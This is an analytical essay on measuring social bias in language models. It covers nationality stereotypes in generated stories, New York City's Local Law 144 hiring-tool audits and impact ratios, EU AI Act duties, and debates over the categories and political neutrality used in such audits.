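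A ratio based on counts also treats all struggling students alike. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John, the star of the Spanish class, tutors her in Spanish, her native language. No statistic about American schools explains that plot. Shieh and colleagues found it by reading the stories.

Their data come from August to November 2023, and the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) are now several generations old. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 leading models in ten languages and still found harmful stereotypes, which varied with the language of the prompt. The problem has evidently outlasted the 2023 models, but the newer study does not provide an up-to-date ratio.

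### What the word "American" did

Every unequal prompt in the 2023 data calls the dominant character American and leaves the other character's nationality open, so a model might make the second character foreign for contrast. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often characters in the same stories had a link to another country: 8,919 in the subordinate role and 145 in the dominant role, a ratio of 61.5.

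The prompts inflate this figure. The dominant character was already American, so only an immigrant or an American of foreign descent could count as a foreign character in that role. Characters of Italian origin made up 42% of the dominant cases, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, for 292,500 stories, with the dominant character coming from each of 195 countries. The other character had a different nationality in only 172 stories: 21 of the 1,500 about someone from the United States (1.4%) and 151 of the 291,000 about everyone else (0.05%). The model was therefore much more likely to pair a dominant American character with a foreigner who needed help, a difference that would not appear if it simply favored whichever country the prompt named.

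The researchers also argue that the change of model made little difference, because the earlier rate was 1.8%. But they divided by all 500,000 earlier stories, and half of those came from prompts without a subordinate character. In the other half, the unequal stories, the rate was 3.6%, so the newer model did this less than half as often. The wording also changed, from "American" to "from the United States", and 21 stories are not many. To separate nationality from role, researchers would need to give the nationality to each character in turn, and then to neither.

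Nguyen and colleagues also put a number on the complaint that models flatten people into a single type. They used entropy, which is low when a few roles account for most appearances:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's appearances that fall in each role. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine scored 2.75, equivalent to about seven equally common roles. In 59% of their appearances, they were new employees mentored by an American software developer. A group that includes France, Germany, Japan and Brazil scored 4.27, equivalent to about 19 equally common roles. But a group containing China, Mexico, Thailand and Venezuela scored highest, at 4.66. The flattening therefore affects some countries, but it doesn't divide neatly between rich countries and the rest.

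### Measuring an authority relation

The subordination ratio concerns who needs help, but not whose word counts as knowledge. Grammar can indicate whose word does. "The drug caused the rash" states a claim as fact, "the patient says the drug caused the rash" attributes it to the patient, and replacing "says" with "claims" adds doubt.

A researcher could write short case files containing this claim, with the doctor making it in some and the patient in others. Half the files would contain weak evidence, for instance that the rash began in the same week as the treatment. The other half would contain strong evidence, that the rash cleared when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. A model would summarise each file many times, and coders would record how often the summaries presented the claim as fact. The figures below are invented.

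| Who makes the claim | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 80% |
| Patient | 20% | 60% |

The average effect of the speaker is [(50 − 20) + (80 − 60)] / 2 = 25 points, and the average effect of the evidence is [(80 − 50) + (60 − 20)] / 2 = 35 points. This imaginary model responds to rank, but less than it responds to evidence.

The effect of who is speaking might still be reasonable, since doctors know more about drugs. To check, the researcher could add a claim about something doctors have no special knowledge of, such as whether anyone at the clinic answered the phone. If the model's outputs still presented the doctor's version as fact more often than the patient's, expertise would not explain the gap. The researcher would need to analyze claims about pain separately, because only the patient can feel it and medical writers have good reason to write "the patient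 reports".

Attribution can weaken a claim, but it can also strengthen it, as in "as Marie Curie showed". The coders would have to distinguish attributions that strengthen a claim from those that weaken it, and the researcher could check their coding by asking other readers how far they believed each summary. To find out whether the model had inherited the pattern, the researcher would also need to measure clinical text from its training corpus in the same way.

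### The dispute over counting

Critics of bias measurement object that it turns a political question into a technical one. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to examine the power technologists have over the communities their systems affect, but no score for a model's output measures that power. Nguyen and colleagues draw on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory of data colonialism, in which quantifying social relations helps keep colonial power in place.

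A company could bring its subordination ratio down to 1 by having software swap the names in its stories. Its score would be perfect, but the plots would stay the same, with Sarah in Maria's place, and the people described would have no more say than before. The critics have a real example in BBQ accuracy, which companies publish as a measure of bias although it tracks reasoning ability more closely.

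Bommasani and Liang reply that checking whether an attempt to reduce bias has worked requires a measure that should fall if it has. A developer cannot act on the complaint that a model "reproduces domination" without knowing which outputs need to change. They also argue that stating the reference makes the political choice explicit and lets people with different values calculate different scores from the same outputs.

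The critics also rely on counting, and they can do so without hypocrisy. Blodgett and colleagues' most damaging finding is that only four of the 146 papers proposed a way to measure unfair allocation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a theory that treats quantification as a tool of colonial power, but their own paper analyses hundreds of thousands of stories. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. Outsiders can also use numbers against experts, as Nguyen and colleagues do against AI companies.

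Much of the dispute is about different stages of the same process. The critics are right that choosing a definition of bias is a political act and that more data cannot settle the choice. But once someone has chosen a definition, others need an indicator to check the claim, as the measurement researchers rightly argue. The danger is greatest when a company chooses the definition, the indicator and the reference by itself and publishes only the score.

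### Which critical claims survive

A critical claim can become a score if it predicts a difference that might turn out to be zero. Several of them do.

| Claim | Possible score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models exaggerate what is common | Distance from the training corpus at a temperature of 1 | Whether the exaggeration harms anyone |
| Models give high-ranking speakers more credit | Gap in claims stated as fact, with equal evidence | Whether an institution acts on the text |
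| Models rank varieties of a language | Gap in ratings of the same message | How the ranking arose |
| Old categories last longest in forms | Rate in forms minus rate in essays | What the form does to the person it describes |
| Models cast some groups as dependants | Subordination ratio, with nationality rotated between roles | What kind of dependence the story shows |

Researchers can use bias audits to measure only part of what Fricker means by a missing concept. They can write a test item about sexual harassment because it now has a name, but not about a wrong that still has none. They can also partly test Harding's claim about shared assumptions by comparing one group of raters with people from outside it.

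Positionality cannot be reduced to a single number, because it has no zero point. Researchers can still measure how much a model's answers shift when they change the corpus, the system prompt or the user's question. An audit cannot test Lund and Teel's statement that selectivity is always a form of power, because every text is selective.

Foucault's *dispositif* includes the clinic, the insurer and the filing system as well as the text, so no score for a model's output can measure it. Researchers would have to count things such as how many clinics keep a category that a model drafted, how many patients lose treatment because of that category, and how many of those patients get it changed.

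## Bias audits in law and the categories they use

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish a bias score for the software that screens their job applicants. The score compares groups of people, and the city took its list of groups from a form that American employers have filled in for the federal government since the 1960s. An audit can therefore inherit an institution's categories, much as a language model can.

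### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". This is software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and whose output outweighs or overrules every other factor in the decision. A language model that ranks CVs would qualify if an employer relied on it that heavily.

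Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but they need not offer a different process. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. Its categories come from the EEO-1, a report on the make-up of a company's workforce that employers send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The rule's examples use two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more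 races. The auditor compares the sexes, the racial groups, and combinations such as Asian women. For each group the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most often selected group

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview.

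The law sets no minimum ratio. In practice, people compare the ratio with 0.8, because federal guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination.

### How categories decide the finding

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. An auditor who divides group B into two subgroups can get a different finding from the same decisions.

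| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio with B whole | Ratio with B divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 | – |
| B, first subgroup | 50 | 32 | 64% | – | 1.00 |
| B, second subgroup | 50 | 18 | 36% | – | 0.56 |

When B is treated as one group, both A and B have ratios above 0.8. Splitting B raises the top rate to 64%, and the second subgroup's ratio falls far below 0.8. The gap between the subgroups is also statistically significant, unlike the gap between A and B.

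The federal form combines groups this way, counting people with origins in East Asia, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent as Asian, and people with origins in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa as White. In the 75,000 school stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, models never made a character called Ahmed the star student. An audit using the federal form would usually count an applicant called Ahmed as White.

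Dividing groups further makes the ratios less reliable, because ratios for small groups vary a great deal by chance. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. In the city's own worked example, which covers about 2,600 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

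If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the rule lets the auditor leave its ratio out of the summary, but the auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate. The exemption prevents false alarms, but it mainly disadvantages Indigenous applicants, the group auditors leave out most often.

An audit's result depends on which jobs it combines as much as on which people it combines. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications that a company called pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the company's models recommended some of the applicants. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then calculated the ratio for each job and, after correcting for the number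 of comparisons, found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the jobs they could test. Those jobs had received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. A model might choose a group too often for warehouse jobs and too seldom for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. Federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately, but New York lets auditors pool data from many jobs and employers. Only 40% of the applicants had stated their race, so the exact figures are uncertain. Because the models judged games rather than text, the study is evidence of how audits can miss bias but not of what language models inherit.

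### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may consider its software exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

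Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have reason to withhold a low ratio, because an applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. The published results therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

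Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit may contain twenty ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

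Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, then

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

If 50 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected and another 50 applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If the most often selected group has a rate of 60%, the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.11. By this method, the true value of 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups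 like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### Weak enforcement and a disappearing form

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The city checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Hoodline (2026) reported that the city received only two complaints in the period. A low number is to be expected if most callers were sent to the wrong place and few applicants know that software rejected them.

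The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it refused to look for violations beyond those that people complain about and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

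WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

The federal government is abandoning the standards the city's law relies on. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring companies to report the make-up of their workforces, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The city's rule takes its categories from that report. The city could copy the categories into its own rule, but employers would have less reason to collect the data. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is also close to withdrawing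 its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently those that contain the four-fifths rule.

New York State's human rights law, by contrast, has stated since December 2025 that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended to discriminate, according to Mondaq's *New York State and City Legislative Update*. An employer whose AI tool has such an effect must show that its use is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. This gives employers a stronger reason to choose fair tools, but it may also discourage them from publishing a low ratio.

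### The European Union's duties

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as "high-risk", along with systems for purposes such as grading students and assessing credit. The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. Unlike New York's rule, the Act does not list the groups to compare or prescribe a ratio. It also requires no outside auditor for hiring tools, whose providers assess their own compliance.

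None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for hiring tools, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Leaving the groups open lets a provider test for the kinds of discrimination that are common where it sells the product, but also lets it choose groups that make the product look good. Some providers will lack the data to test for racial bias. France, for example, tightly restricts the collection of data on race, so a French employer could rarely calculate the ratios by race that New York requires. The Act allows providers to process sensitive data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary.

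### What an audit assumes about race and sex

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers doing technical work on fairness rarely ask what a group is. They criticize the idea that sex is a single trait that a researcher could change while holding everything else about a person constant.

A test that changes "Greg" to "Emily" on a CV treats being a woman as a fact separate from everything else on the CV. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of those other facts are part of what it means, socially, to be a woman. For instance, women are more likely than men to have left work to raise children. If the CV shows no such break, the test compares a man with a woman whose career has followed a typical man's course. A hiring tool could pass the test and still mark down everyone who took time off for children. Deciding whether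 that is sex discrimination requires a view about how society treats women and which parts of that treatment are wrong.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, show why the choice matters. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within most departments the gap disappeared or favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. There is little sign of discrimination if the choice of department is treated as separate from sex. But someone who thinks that schools and families steer women away from certain subjects, and that this steering is part of what sex means in that society, may think the university should answer for the overall gap.

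The argument casts much more doubt on a passed audit than on a failed one. If a tool rejects Emily and accepts Greg on identical CVs, it has treated two applicants differently because their names signal their sex, and we can object to that without any theory of gender. The same is true of the name swaps in standard bias tests.

Names are an imperfect way to test for racial bias because they also signal class. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. S. Michael Gaddis later found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of educated Black mothers. An employer or model that marks down a CV with the name Jamal may therefore be responding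 partly to assumptions about class. To separate the effects of race and class, a tester needs names that signal different races but are common among families with similar levels of education.

The federal form has no categories for some groups, such as castes. Caste is a hereditary ranking found mainly in South Asia, where a surname often reveals it. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, but the form puts a Brahmin, from the top of the ranking, and a Dalit, from the bottom, in the same Asian category. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested GPT-5 on 105 sentences with the caste left blank, such as one about a sewage cleaner, and the model filled in the stereotyped caste in about three quarters of them. A hiring tool with the same associations could reject most Dalit applicants, and an audit under New York's rule would not detect the disparity.

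### Why enforcement needs fixed categories

An inspector who has to check hundreds of employers can't decide how to group applicants separately for each one. A fixed list of groups allows comparisons between employers and from year to year. It also stops employers from searching for a way to divide applicants that produces good ratios, and stops critics from dividing them repeatedly until chance produces a low ratio.

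Collecting data in official categories can also help the people in them. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, called on readers to defend the federal workforce report before the EEOC abolished it. The main reason, given in the title, is that without figures an employer can deny that a gap exists. Similarly, Bowker and Star found that a list of nursing tasks made nurses' work visible to hospital managers.

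A category can be socially constructed and still determine who gets a job, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not refute this reply. It does show that an audit that finds no bias against the listed groups provides little evidence about anyone else. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require tests for more groups. If the regulator names these groups before the auditor sees the results, the list can grow without letting either side pick the finding it wants.

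### Political neutrality as a rival standard

Another standard for auditing language models is whether they favour a political side. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and open about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

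The order applies to what the government buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Its guidance relies largely on vendor documents, such as a description of the model and its rules for acceptable use, and on a way for users to report bad outputs.

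Supporters of the order think models carry the assumptions of universities, large news organisations and technology companies' policy staff. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Some research supports this view. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in open training text, and an even larger imbalance in post-training text. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 Americans rated models' answers to political questions, and both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in most models.

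Critics of the order think that models mainly carry the assumptions of institutions that have long favoured men, white people and Western countries, and that post-training corrects a few of those assumptions. They see the order as a government imposing its own ideology and calling it neutrality. The order describes "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma that includes the ideas of unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Much of the research on bias in language models depends on these ideas, and New York's rule requires auditors to report results for "intersectional categories".

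The two sides are partly describing different outputs. A model can favour left-wing policies when asked about taxes and still make nearly every nurse in its stories a woman, and the evidence suggests that many models have done both. Both sides would call a picture of a Black Viking king inaccurate if the user had asked for a historical portrait. They disagree most when no fact settles the answer. If a user asks for a picture of a company's board, one side may want it to look like today's boards, and the other may want it to show that anyone can sit on one.

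Companies have developed their own tests of political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposing political positions. Another model then judges whether the two answers show equal effort and quality. Anthropic's two leading models at the time scored about 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%. A month earlier OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias.

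Both companies used their own models as the main judges, so they could miss a slant that the judge shares with the model being tested. Anthropic reduced this risk by repeating the judging with a competitor's model and publishing its prompts. OpenAI's estimate is much harder to check because it depends on private conversations.

These tests divide American politics into left and right, as Ceron and colleagues did, so a model can score well even if it never mentions a position that both parties reject. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy, as it would if a model gave both sides the same credit on whether childhood vaccines cause autism.

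### When an audit checks an institution

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that many of these audits examined an organisation's internal controls instead of its actual work, and he called them "rituals of verification" that can reassure the public without revealing much. An organisation may produce documents for the auditor and otherwise carry on as before, or its staff may begin to do whatever the auditor can measure. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

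Gerchick and colleagues found audits under New York City's Local Law 144 that gave invented applicants scores from a random-number generator, so the results provided no information about a real tool. Another audit of invented applicants marked every result in green for "clear". One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", and the researchers found no tool that it had failed. By 2025, state officials were reviewing how the city checked companies' summaries of their audits. The city responded to the criticism mainly by promising better procedures.

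The rules make this more likely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and may not rehire a strict one.

However, Power's account doesn't fit every case. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies where the city had found one. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in data from a company whose own researchers had published only reassuring averages, and the company had no right under their agreement to block the results. In both cases, outsiders with no stake in a good result re-examined the same material and were free to group it differently. The White House guidance and the European rules for hiring tools depend mainly on documents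 and checks by the companies themselves, so by this standard they are more likely to produce reassurance than scrutiny.

Even a weak audit can change what an institution does. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York because of the law. It is unclear whether its applicants are better or worse off, because no law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for their human recruiters.
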